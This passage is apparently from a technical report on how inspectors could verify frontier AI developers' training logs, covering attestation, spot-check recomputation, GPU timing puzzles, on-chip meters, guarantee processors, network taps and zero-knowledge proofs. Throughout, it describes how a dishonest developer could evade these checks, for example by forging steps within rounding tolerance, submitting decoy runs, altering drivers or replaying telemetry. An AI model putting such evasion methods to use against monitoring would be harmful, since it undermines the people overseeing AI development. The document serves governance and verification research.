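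Ordinary tamper-evident logging doesn't help much here. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, a 2025 paper, defines security as protecting log entries written before an attacker gains root access. A developer has root access from the first training step, so there are no earlier entries to protect.

The best remedy is probably a disk image that lets nobody log in as administrator. AWS notes that customers could already configure servers to shut out their own administrators, but couldn't verify that a particular server had that configuration. Attestation lets them verify it. An inspector who has approved such an image only has to worry about software bugs and attacks from outside the operating system, and doesn't have to trust everyone who would otherwise have an administrator password.

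Somebody still has to work out which measurements are correct. *TPMSpy* (2026) reports that measured boot behaves differently across vendors, versions and configurations, and that most boot components lack a precise description of how they use the TPM. A data centre with four generations of servers may need four or more sets of reference values, and a new set after each firmware update. The Trusted Computing Group suggests that software vendors pay for one trusted audit that all their customers can rely on. A shared audit might work for a small logging agent that many developers use.

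It would not work for a training script that the developer keeps secret. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes running automated checks on secret code inside a protected environment. One program builds the code and signs a record linking the source to the finished file. Another runs the checks and signs a record linking the same source to their results. The inspector can then match the results to the file that a server loaded, without seeing the source or the file. Imamura's prototype runs Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for security problems. The developer could run many checks and show only the favorable results, so the inspector should specify the checks beforehand. Bandit also would not flag a line that multiplies the loss by 0.9, so somebody would have to write a check for that.

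Even flawless measurements of the CPU's software don't cover the GPU. The agent reads the loss from the training program after the GPU has finished, and the TPM has no record of what the GPU computed.

### Recomputing a random sample

A plausible loss curve is very weak evidence that a training run took place. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested statistical detectors on 2,700 training runs of three small neural networks. Some of the runs had flipped gradients or wrong labels, and others were completely fabricated. Gradient statistics exposed flipping when it was severe enough, but none of the detectors could distinguish genuine runs from forgeries that replayed statistics from genuine training.

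The alternative is to repeat a few steps of the training. If both sides start from the same state and use the same batches, their results will match apart from small rounding differences. Repeating the whole run from different random starting weights would not be a reliable check, because even two honest runs would end with different models.

In SciCheck, the trainer divides the run into short segments and saves the files needed to repeat each one. At the end of every epoch (a full pass through the data), the trainer combines the hashes of these files in a Merkle tree, which has a single hash at its root, and publishes the root. The segments to check are chosen only after this, using a random number that could come from the next block of a public blockchain, which nobody can know in advance. The verifier reruns the chosen segments and compares the weights at the end of each with the saved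 ones.

If a fraction *f* of the steps are false, a random check misses them with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *k* independent checks catch at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 5 per cent of the steps are false and the inspector recomputes 60, the chance of missing every false step is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046. The inspector therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

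| Share of steps that are false | Chance of detection with 60 checks | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 45.3% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5.8% | 2,995 |

The length of the run does not appear in the formula, so 60 checks work as well on a million steps as on 10,000. The first check would expose a developer who has invented the whole curve, but small edits are hard to find. If the developer has hidden a suspicious jump in the reward by falsifying 20 steps out of 10,000, 60 checks have only an 11 per cent chance of finding a falsified step. A decoy run passes every check, because all of its steps are real.

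The formula also assumes that the developer cannot predict the checks. If an inspector promises exactly 60 checks and reveals them during the run, the developer can safely falsify the rest of the run after the sixtieth. Each check must also detect a false step when it examines one. SciCheck builds on a scheme called Proof-of-Learning, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that later researchers found ways to construct logs that pass the earlier scheme's checks with less computation than honest training requires.

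### What the inspector needs in order to recompute

To recompute the loss at step 4,000, the inspector needs the weights at that step, the batch, the training code and any random choices, such as which parts of the network were switched off. Checking that the model then learned from the batch as claimed also requires the optimiser state and the next set of weights. The developer must commit to all of this before knowing which steps the inspector will choose.

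Each saved state of an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Adam takes about 96 gigabytes, because every parameter needs four bytes for its weight and four for each of Adam's two running averages. Saving a state every 100 steps in a 10,000-step run would take nearly 10 terabytes. SciCheck lets the trainer delete the unselected segments after each epoch, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in the experiments. But developers often train language models on most of their data only once, so an inspector would have to select segments more often than once per epoch to get the same saving.

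Recomputing can be fast for small models. SciCheck's spot checks took under 1.5 seconds per submission on networks with at most 500,000 parameters. Suppose instead that a large model's training run uses 10²⁴ operations over 100,000 steps, or 10¹⁹ per step. A CPU server that performs 10¹³ operations per second would need about 12 days to recompute one step and nearly two years to recompute 60. Eight GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second could recompute all 60 in about 21 hours. An inspector of frontier models would therefore need some trusted GPUs, though far fewer than the developer.

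Hardware differences complicate the comparison. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example in which the same calculation produces 0 on NVIDIA's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100. Such discrepancies can accumulate over a run until the two models have different weights. The inspector must therefore allow some tolerance, and a dishonest developer can hide changes within that tolerance.

Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than any of these, because developers are most reluctant to hand over their weights, data and code.

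### Letting a protected CPU check the GPU

Ge and colleagues' system for differentially private training avoids this problem by running the checks inside a confidential VM on the developer's own machine. The VM runs on the CPU, holds the official copy of the weights and optimiser state, and chooses the random seeds. The GPU is untrusted. Each training step works as follows.

1. The GPU computes a gradient for every example in the batch, clips each one to a maximum length and sends the VM their average.
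2. The VM rejects the average if it is longer than the clipping limit allows. It then decides at random, with a probability of 10 per cent in the main experiments, whether to check the step.
3. If it does, it saves the current state and puts the recomputation in a queue for other CPU cores to work through in the background.
4. The VM sends the GPU the seed for the privacy noise. Both sides add the same noise and make the same update, so the full model does not have to travel between them.

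The VM certifies the final model only after every queued check has passed. The GPU must commit to its answer before the VM makes the random choice. If the trainer falsifies *M* steps and the VM checks each step with probability *p*, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*. When *p* is 10 per cent, the chance is 88 per cent for the 20 false steps in the earlier example and 99.5 per cent for 50. At that rate, however, a run of 10,000 steps would need about 1,000 checks instead of 60.

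Ge and colleagues measured the overhead with one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU and an AMD SEV-SNP VM that had 64 CPUs and 512 GB of memory. They fine-tuned small language models on text generation and classification tasks. These are four of the eight combinations they report.

| Model and task | Extra time, checking 10% of steps | Extra time, checking 15% | Training entirely on the CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
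| GPT-2 Medium, E2E | 4.4% | 14.2% | 8.4 times as long |
| GPT-2 Small, E2E | 6.9% | 17.7% | 9.2 times as long |
| RoBERTa Large, QQP | 10.8% | 26.2% | 9.0 times as long |
| RoBERTa Base, MNLI | 14.9% | 26.3% | 8.0 times as long |

The sharp rise between 10 and 15 per cent occurs mostly because checks start arriving faster than the background CPU cores can finish them, so the GPU has to wait. The largest of these models has only about 355 million parameters, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen with a model a thousand times larger.

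They also studied how much a trainer could gain by cheating on only a few steps. The attacker used forged gradients to pull the official model towards a secret non-private one, choosing the moments when this worked best. With 50 forged steps, accuracy or text quality improved by less than one point on every task except one, where it improved by about 2.3 points. That supports their decision to tolerate rare cheating, but on CIFAR-10, an image classification task, 120 forged steps raised accuracy from 72 to 85 per cent under the loosest privacy setting. Falsifying a training log is also different, since a developer may need to change only a handful of entries to hide what happened.

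Their treatment of rounding differences could be useful well beyond privacy. The VM adds small discrepancies to a running total and stops the run if the total becomes too large. When it finds a large discrepancy, it repeats the calculation at higher precision and accepts the step only if the two results are close enough. It also limits how often this can happen. A cheat who always stays just inside the tolerance will therefore eventually reach one of these limits. For GPT-2, they calculate at most a 5 per cent chance that accepted discrepancies add up to more than about 9.5 fully forged steps. However, the thresholds depend on the GPU and software, and the researchers tested the final settings for false alarms on only one new run.

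The system does not currently sign losses, but adding this would be fairly simple. The GPU would send its loss with each gradient, and the VM would log the value and compare it with its own result on the steps it checks. The losses for the other 90 per cent of steps would still come from the developer's GPU, and the developer's main reason to report them honestly would be the risk of a random check.

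### Timing the GPU

Another way to get evidence from an untrusted GPU is to give it a task and time the answer. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) used this method on an A100. Its program computes a checksum of its own code while occupying nearly the whole GPU. The checksum depends on a random challenge, and an SGX enclave on the same server checks both the answer and the time. If an attacker changes the program, the answer should be wrong or late.

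The timing check could detect a single added instruction. The genuine program took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the alarm threshold was 0.4964 seconds. With one do-nothing instruction added to its main loop, the program took 0.4966 seconds. But this version lacked a defence against an attacker who runs altered code while computing the checksum of a clean copy. Adding the defence reduced the program to 75 per cent of the GPU's peak performance and made inserted instructions harder to detect.

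SAGE also assumes that the verifier knows the exact GPU model and clock speed, and that attackers can change only software. Those are reasonable assumptions for a company worried about hackers, but a developer under inspection can open the server and install a faster GPU.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes less and accepts weaker evidence. It considers four settings.

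| Host | GPU | What timing puzzles might add |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | Untrusted | Statistical signs that other work is competing for the GPU |
| Protected environment on the CPU | Untrusted | The same signs, with a safer place to create puzzles and record answers |
| Confidential mode | Confidential mode | Information about GPU use that attestation leaves out |
| Trusted, for example tamper-resistant | Untrusted | Rough readings of the GPU's activity |

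They focus on the hardest setting, where both sides are untrusted, and test four kinds of puzzle. The first requires many parallel guesses to find a suitable hash. The second requires a long series of calculations that the GPU must do in order. The third requires multiplying large matrices, which uses the same specialised circuits as most AI training. The fourth requires a calculation over a large block of random data that should already be in the GPU's own memory.

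The first three puzzles took longer when a language model was running on the same GPU. In the hashing test on a T4, a model that used 9 gigabytes of memory caused a longer delay than one that used 2 gigabytes. The memory puzzle gave the clearest result. The researchers put a 60-gigabyte block on an H100 and ran the test 550 times. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in ordinary server memory instead. A language model with 72 billion parameters left too little room on the GPU for the block, so the delay revealed that the model was there.

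The compute puzzles used noticeable power and slowed the language models when the puzzles ran continuously. The memory puzzle used very little power because it ran only at random moments, up to two minutes apart, but it needed most of the H100's memory all the time. It therefore seems best suited to GPUs that a developer claims are idle. If the puzzle's memory block has to stay in place, little memory is left for secretly training a large model.

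These puzzles could expose a false log, for instance by showing that a GPU was busy during a declared pause, but they cannot confirm a loss value. Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would give false alarms or miss hidden work, and do not present the tests as proof of correct execution. The competing workloads were language models generating text, so it is unclear how well the tests would detect a training run whose owner was trying to evade them.

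### Starting with open GPU counters

A less demanding proposal starts with readings that GPUs already report, such as power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Publicly funded computing centres would publish these readings from known training runs, labelled with what each machine was doing. Researchers could use the archive to develop methods of detecting training and try to defeat them, then add network monitoring, external power measurements and attestation later. Switzerland's Alps system is an appealing place to start. It has more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips, and Swiss researchers used it to train Apertus, a language model whose weights and data are public, so the labels would reveal few secrets.

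Some evidence suggests the readings would be informative. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy from counters sampled once a second, when the operator was not trying to deceive them. But host software reports the counters, so a developer can alter them or replay old ones. The organisations that volunteer would also tend to be those that worry inspectors least, and a company might cite its participation as a reason to avoid stricter checks. The archive would be useful mainly for research, because frontier developers are unlikely to publish labelled data from their own runs and independent researchers rarely have access to machines of that size.

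## The case for measuring with separate hardware or without trusted chips

An inspector could trust GPU readings more if they never passed through the developer's software. Some researchers would go further and avoid any evidence that depends on the developer's own CPUs and GPUs. Petrie and Aarne point out that security is only one of many priorities for a high-performance CPU, and that people sometimes find serious flaws in confidential computing. An inspector who accepts a signature from such a chip also has to trust its manufacturer.

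Trust in a chip is hardest to establish between rival states. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends putting very little effort into general-purpose chips that two rival states could both trust. It cites researchers who sabotaged chips by changing only the doping, the trace chemicals that give silicon its electrical properties. Such changes are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

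The alternative is to measure with parts simple enough to inspect, or with equipment that each side supplies for itself. But simple equipment tends to measure physical quantities, such as operations or network traffic. A training metric, such as a reward of 0.7, is a number that a program assigns, so something has to link it to those physical measurements.

### Counting operations on the chip

NVIDIA's H100 already counts its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips, mainly to help engineers find why a program is slow. The user can reset these counters. A *secure meter* would be a counter that the user can't reset or alter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a scheme in which the chip generates a key pair, the inspector receives the public key before measurement starts, and the chip signs each reading with the private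 key. The root of trust is still a key inside the accelerator (the GPU or similar chip), as in confidential mode, but the circuit around it can be much simpler. A meter and a small cryptographic module might be enough, without a protected environment for running software.

The developer might try to erase part of the count by cutting the power. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is too slow to record every operation and wears out with use. One solution is to save the count to flash every hour and include a capacitor that holds enough energy for one more save when the power fails.

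*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs. The cheapest adapts the chip's existing counters, but it offers the least protection against a dishonest owner because firmware can access them. The second spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance of computation that shrinks with use. Each block would need under 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. The third puts the meter in a separate processor. No working prototypes of on-chip metering existed as of April 2026, and the paper cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, then another 4 years for the chips to become widespread.

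Even a perfect meter can't show what all the operations it counts were used for. Suppose the meters on a cluster add up to 6.4 × 10²² operations, and the developer declares that they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 4.8 × 10²². The developer may have recomputed some intermediate results to save memory, which adds about a third and would explain the whole difference. Or they may have trained the declared model without recomputing anything and used the other 1.6 × 10²² operations for something else.

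The count is even less informative about reward, because an agent that fails every test can use as many operations as one that passes them all. To connect the count to a reward curve, the inspector needs evidence of which program performed the operations, which requires attesting the software or recomputing some of the work. A secure meter would still be a useful addition to a signed log, because the inspector could ask about any operations that the declared runs don't explain.

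### A guarantee processor beside the accelerator

Petrie and Aarne propose a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, which adds a second, much simpler chip to each accelerator. This *guarantee processor* would observe the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic or power use, check them against an agreed rule, and sign the result. A tamper-protected enclosure would surround both chips. The design is flexible because the rules can change after installation if enough of the agreed parties approve the update. The checks run locally, so a developer could prove that a run stayed below a compute limit without showing anyone the model.

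The root of trust is a key in the guarantee processor, so the inspector does not have to trust the GPU's own key. The processor's design can be open-source, and outsiders can compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. A cautious buyer could also install three processors from different manufacturers and accept the majority result.

The developer must not be able to route data around the guarantee processor. For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne suggest an interlock, in which everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. The network card is a promising place for this because it already handles traffic to other servers and can read the GPU's memory. Plugging a guarantee processor into a spare expansion slot would be easier, but a sophisticated developer might falsify the memory readings before they reach it. This option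 also conflicted with NVIDIA's confidential computing, which in April 2025 blocked other companies' devices from reading the GPU's memory directly.

FlexHEG could authenticate a loss value if its guarantee processor also verified what the value represents. Reading 2.31 from the GPU's memory would not establish that it was the average error on the declared batch. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell GPU. It could then recompute random parts of a step, as the confidential VM does in Ge and colleagues' system, and sign the loss only if the results match.

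Reward is harder to verify when a script on another server scores a coding agent. Either that server would need protection too, as it would with a confidential VM, or the guarantee processor beside the GPU would have to rerun the tests.

An existing flexHEG prototype takes high-resolution power measurements, which are difficult to fake without altering the hardware but are only distantly related to a loss curve. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years to build guarantee processors into new accelerators, and that those chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. Even if a manufacturer had started when they published in April 2025, the shortest estimate would run to about the end of 2028, so only retrofits had a realistic chance of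 meeting that goal.

### Seals, and a data centre that both sides inspect

A developer who can open a server can try to copy a meter's signing key or feed the meter a false signal. A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it, while a *tamper-responsive* enclosure reacts to the intrusion, usually by erasing its keys. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* discusses ways to detect a break-in, such as a conductive mesh in the walls, or radio waves whose reflections change when somebody drills a hole. The enclosure could even respond by igniting a layer of reactive particles that destroys the chip with heat. Another option is to derive the signing key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Drilling through the wall changes these variations, so the chip can no longer produce the key, even if the power was off at the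 time.

Companies already sell similar protection for cryptographic processors. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating under the US standard FIPS 140. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although an older IBM model was broken. AI chips draw hundreds of watts, so their enclosures would have to release far more heat. Seals and cameras like those inspectors use to monitor nuclear material would be simpler. Some Cold War seals turned out to be breakable, but an attacker would probably struggle to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

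An enclosure only protects measurements made by other means, so a misleading training program can still produce a false training curve while the seal is intact.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes a system that combines narrow-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres with a separate data centre that the parties have verified together. Trust in this separate facility would rest on the parties' own inspections. To check a loss value, the developer would submit the weights, batch and code for step 4,000, and the facility would recompute the loss and reveal only whether it matched. To check reward, the facility would also need the agent's attempts and the tests. The verification hardware in the original data centre would have to show that the submitted weights were the ones used in training, because otherwise the developer could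 submit a decoy run.

The Oxford report considers such a scheme possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", because every party must be confident that the infrastructure will not leak the workloads. The pessimistic view seems more plausible for frontier models, because the developer would put its most valuable secrets on machines that a rival helped choose.

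### From captured traffic to a verdict

Cankaya's design aims to recompute the developer's work without any computer that both sides trust. Each side brings its own computers, which check one another. Both sides need to trust only a few simple parts, most of them optical. One is a fibre splitter, which copies a light signal into two fibres. It can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, and either side can inspect it under a microscope. Another is a data diode, which lets a signal through in only one direction.

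The paper follows one request to a finished model through the system.

1. The request enters a group of AI servers, and the answer leaves over the same link. A network tap on the link receives a copy of everything, including file transfers and other users' traffic.
2. The tap hashes groups of packets without interpreting their contents. Ideally it has no software for an attacker to change.
3. The hashes leave through a splitter, so both sides receive the same ones. A device that the developer controls converts the light to an electrical signal and back, which removes anything the tap might have hidden in the light itself.
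4. The developer recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. They keep the original data and write a manifest of what each stretch of hashes contains.
5. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and sends the selection over a one-way link to an isolated auditing room in the developer's facility.
6. The developer supplies the matching data, the manifest entries, and the details needed to repeat the computation, such as software versions and batch size.
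7. At least three computers from different supply chains receive the same inputs. The developer trusts one of them, the inspector trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, reconstructs the request and reruns it.
8. Each computer also checks whether the work followed the rules, such as using only approved models. If all of them agree, a minimal verdict goes to both sides. If they find a violation, the verdict can simply list the hashes of the suspicious data.

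The developer fails the check if they cannot produce data that match a hash. If the rerun gives a different answer, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, and somebody has to investigate. If the computers disagree, no verdict leaves the room. (An inspector's computer could disagree on purpose to leak one bit of information, so the two sides also need to agree on how many such failures they will tolerate.)

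Rerunning a large model takes fast hardware, which is the hardest kind to trust. Cankaya proposes giving an untrusted GPU the inputs but not the developer's claimed output, so that a sabotaged GPU cannot copy it. A small trusted device then compares the GPU's result with the claimed output.

Suppose the training program sends a metric, such as "step 4,000, loss 2.31", across a tapped link to a tracking server. The tap hashes the record as it passes, so the developer can't edit it later. But the tap would also hash a false loss, and only a rerun in the auditing room could expose it. The rerun would need the weights and the batch, which may never have crossed the link. Reward could be easier to check in some cases. If a coding agent's attempts go to sandboxes beyond the tap, both the attempts and the test results cross the link, so the auditing room could repeat the tests.

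Training is also harder to tap than ordinary use of a model, because the GPUs exchange enormous amounts of data with one another. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the upfront cost of taps at a data centre's boundary is under 0.01 per cent of the data centre's cost. Taps inside the cluster would probably have to sample the traffic. Boundary taps alone would give the inspector no direct record of which GPUs took part in the declared run.

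*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related design that limits what a developer could gain from hidden work. The inspector tests how well a permitted computation predicts the servers' output. Any unpredicted part of the output could carry the results of a hidden run. Cankaya similarly argues that it is much more realistic to keep hidden physical channels, such as radio signals, below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At 1 kilobit per second, an 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter would take about four years to transmit. But the developer could transmit a reward curve in minutes, so this approach protects better against secret models than against secret experiments.

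*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a tap that hashes everything entering and leaving a data centre, with processors from both sides checking the hashes. No one has built the complete system, but some of the components are ordinary products. Frankfurt's stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy, timestamp and record its network traffic. Cankaya wants a system that operators could install in existing data centres within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware. That seems optimistic, since engineers still have to build the taps and the auditing room and test them by attacking them, and the whole site would need continuous physical monitoring.

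### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows a checker that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. A developer could use one to prove that training step 4,000 followed the declared procedure while keeping the weights secret. This would make the root of trust mostly mathematical. Cankaya would replace the auditing room with such proofs if they became practical.

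The obstacle has been the amount of computation needed to produce the proofs. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reviews the earlier systems. ZKML takes about an hour to prove a calculation by an 81-million-parameter model, and zkLLM takes just under 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model. Both cover only the use of a finished model. VeriLoRA covers training, but only one step of fine-tuning a small adapter on a 13-billion-parameter model, which takes about 250 seconds. All three convert the model's calculations to a form of whole-number arithmetic, so they do not prove exactly what the GPU did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates an overhead of about 500,000 times for a whole training run.

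Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would avoid most of this work by proving small random samples. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the architecture, dataset and starting weights. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and network taps hash the traffic between servers. The inspector later chooses a step and some entries in those results. The developer reloads the saved weights, repeats the step on ordinary GPUs, and feeds the values into a public proof program. The program checks that the values match the earlier hashes and that each sampled entry follows from its inputs under the GPU's rounding rules. The inspector receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes.

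With 4,605 sampled entries, the chance of missing an error that affects 1 per cent of a result is about 10⁻²⁰, but a change to one entry in a million would go undetected about 99.5 per cent of the time.

The researchers estimate the following costs for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters.

| What the inspector checks | Proving time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
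| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| Six consecutive layers, forward or backward | 11 minutes | $360 |
| A complete training step | 7 hours | $14,000 |

About 10,600 checks, nearly all of single operations, would cost $326,000, or 0.33 per cent of a $100 million training budget. The overhead on training itself would be about 2 to 10 per cent. Most of that comes from making the GPUs add numbers in the same order every time, which slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent on eight H100s. The figures for larger models are estimates and leave out the overhead of splitting individual layers across several GPUs, as large runs often do. The available settings for doing this reproducibly reduce the bandwidth between those GPUs by 64 to 89 per cent.

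A bigger uncertainty is whether the central step, proving the backward pass in zero knowledge, will work. The backward pass calculates how to change each weight, and nobody has yet proved one for a full language model in the GPU's native arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set a first target of just one million parameters and acknowledge that failure would force them to redesign the protocol. They hope to have a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, around mid-2029.

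The proofs would not remove the need for trusted hardware either. Without an independent record, a developer could publish consistent hashes for a computation that never took place. The design therefore needs either network taps that the inspector owns or attested network cards, which again require trusting a manufacturer.

Loss would fit into this scheme fairly easily. The proof program already supports the logarithms in the loss calculation, but the loss is not among the six results that the GPUs hash in each layer. If the developer also committed to the loss at each step, a proof could tie a loss of 2.31 to the declared weights and batch.

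This approach does not yet cover reward, because the researchers leave reinforcement learning as an open problem. The developer would have to commit to the random seeds for the agent's attempts and to the rule for scoring them, to make both reproducible. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and coding tasks, where a fixed test determines the reward. If another trained model assigns the reward, the developer must also commit to how that model was trained.

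### The reply from supporters of attested VMs

Supporters of attested VMs can answer that new hardware takes years to deploy, while confidential modes are already available. Morrison, who spent 17 years as a federal healthcare regulator, presents EQTY Lab's Verifiable Compute in *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* (2025) and notes that companies still submit test reports as PDFs or even screenshots. A loss curve signed in a confidential VM is much better evidence than a screenshot, even if a well-funded state could forge the curve.

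This is a strong argument against waiting for on-chip meters or built-in guarantee processors. It is weaker against network taps and seals, which operators could add to existing servers once suitable versions exist. But attested VMs still have an advantage for measuring reward, because the scoring script can run inside them.

Cankaya objects that rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone their own. If that is right, the availability of confidential modes today does little to support a treaty. A domestic regulator could still start with attested VMs, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, and much of the software for automated checks could later move to guarantee processors if they have access to the same information.

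## What a GPU attestation report covers and what it omits

An attested VM can produce a trustworthy loss curve only if the GPU that computes the losses is also trustworthy. The main evidence for that is the GPU's attestation report, but NVIDIA publishes few technical details about it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) uses patents, the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, and experiments on a server with AMD processors to reconstruct how the H100 produces its report. The researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, had to infer some steps because much of the firmware is secret.

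### From a fused key to a signed report

During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a secret called the Device Identity Key into each H100. Every GPU has a different key, and nobody can change it later. Gu and colleagues conclude that only SEC2, a small security processor on the chip, can use it. (NVIDIA's public material is inconsistent about whether SEC2 or another security processor handles attestation. They think this makes no difference to security, because both are inside the protected part of the chip.)

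The H100 checks its firmware in a fixed order as it starts, because a secret key would be little help if the developer could load their own firmware onto the processors that use it. On some boards, an external security chip first checks the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor (FSP). The FSP's read-only boot code then checks the same firmware. Next, the driver supplies firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the rest of the GPU. The FSP verifies NVIDIA's signature on the first part of this firmware, and the first part verifies the rest. SEC2 starts after the GSP, but the handover happens inside the chip, where the researchers could not observe it.

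This process is called *secure boot*. It blocks firmware that lacks a valid signature from running, whereas measured boot only records what the machine loads. Red Hat (2026) says the purpose of secure boot on NVIDIA's GPUs is to ensure that the device's owner has not tampered with the firmware. This helps an inspector because the owner is often the developer under inspection.

The GPU signs reports with an attestation key rather than the fused key itself. It derives this second key pair by mixing the fused secret with measurements of its firmware, so different firmware would give a different key. It uses the Device Identity Key to sign a certificate for the attestation key's public half. A valid signature therefore indicates that the report came from a particular chip running particular firmware.

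Five certificates connect the attestation key to NVIDIA. The GPU supplies the first two, which cover the attestation key and the individual device. The driver supplies the other three, the Provisioner, Model and Root certificates. The verifier discards the driver's copy of the root certificate and uses its own, because a malicious driver could supply a false root with a false chain beneath it. The verifier also checks with an online NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, which it might do if somebody had extracted a GPU's key.

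The verifier then requests the report, which contains 64 measurement records. Each record includes a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A separate block lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. The verifier uses these version numbers to download NVIDIA's reference values, which come in signed files with their own certificate chains. It then compares each record with the values NVIDIA allows and fails the GPU if any record doesn't match.

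The verifier looks up reference values by the firmware version the report lists, so a match shows that the firmware is a genuine copy of that version. That version might still be an old one with a known security flaw. An inspector should therefore also set a minimum version.

NVIDIA supplies the fused key, the certificates, the revocation service and the reference values. An inspector can run a verifier locally instead of sending reports to NVIDIA's online attestation service. But according to Intel (2026), whose own attestation service offers this option, the local verifier still gets its reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA, so an inspector who distrusts NVIDIA gains little by running it.

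### What the records leave out

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a security company's test of H100s on Google Cloud, says the measurements cover the VBIOS, the chip's fuses and the firmware that the driver loads. For each of two Blackwell GPUs, Intel's sample attestation result gives the verifier the hardware model, a unique device number, the nonce, the driver and VBIOS versions, and confirmation that secure boot was on and debugging was off. Most of the other fields record whether a certificate or a set of reference values passed its checks.

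None of these fields describes the GPU's workload. Two H100s with the same firmware and settings would produce the same measurements even if one were idle and the other were a month into a forbidden reinforcement learning run.

| What the inspector wants to know | What the GPU's report provides | Where the rest must come from |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a genuine NVIDIA GPU? | Certificates and a device number | Nothing else, if the inspector trusts NVIDIA |
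| Is its firmware unmodified? | Hashes to compare with NVIDIA's values | The inspector's minimum version |
| Is the driver unmodified? | A version number | Measurements of the VM's software |
| Which VM is using the GPU? | Nothing | The driver inside the VM |
| Which program is the GPU running? | Nothing | Measurements and a review of the training code |
| Which data and weights is it using? | Nothing | Hashes that software in the VM computes |
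| How long has the job been running? | Nothing | A signed log with published entries |
| What was the loss at step 4,000? | Nothing | The logging agent |

According to CENSUS, the GPU measures the firmware that the driver gives it but doesn't measure the driver itself. A developer could modify the driver and still have it load NVIDIA's genuine firmware, and every GPU measurement would be correct. Intel's sample result is easy to misread on this point because several of its successful checks have "driver" in their names, such as one for the driver's version. CENSUS recommends checking the driver from the CPU side with IMA or dm-verity, the same Linux tools that can protect a logging agent on an ordinary server.

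CENSUS found that the report also omits the GPU's "ready" state. After each restart, software in the VM has to switch the GPU to this state before it will accept work, normally once the attestation checks have passed. This helps customers avoid using an unchecked GPU by accident, but an inspector can't treat a running job as proof that anybody did the checks.

A developer could get a GPU's signature on a loss value through the report's 32-byte nonce, which the requester supplies. The developer would hash "step 4,000, loss 2.31" and submit the hash as the nonce, and the GPU would sign it. But the GPU, like a TPM, doesn't check whether the loss value is correct, so it would also sign a hash of "loss 0.31".

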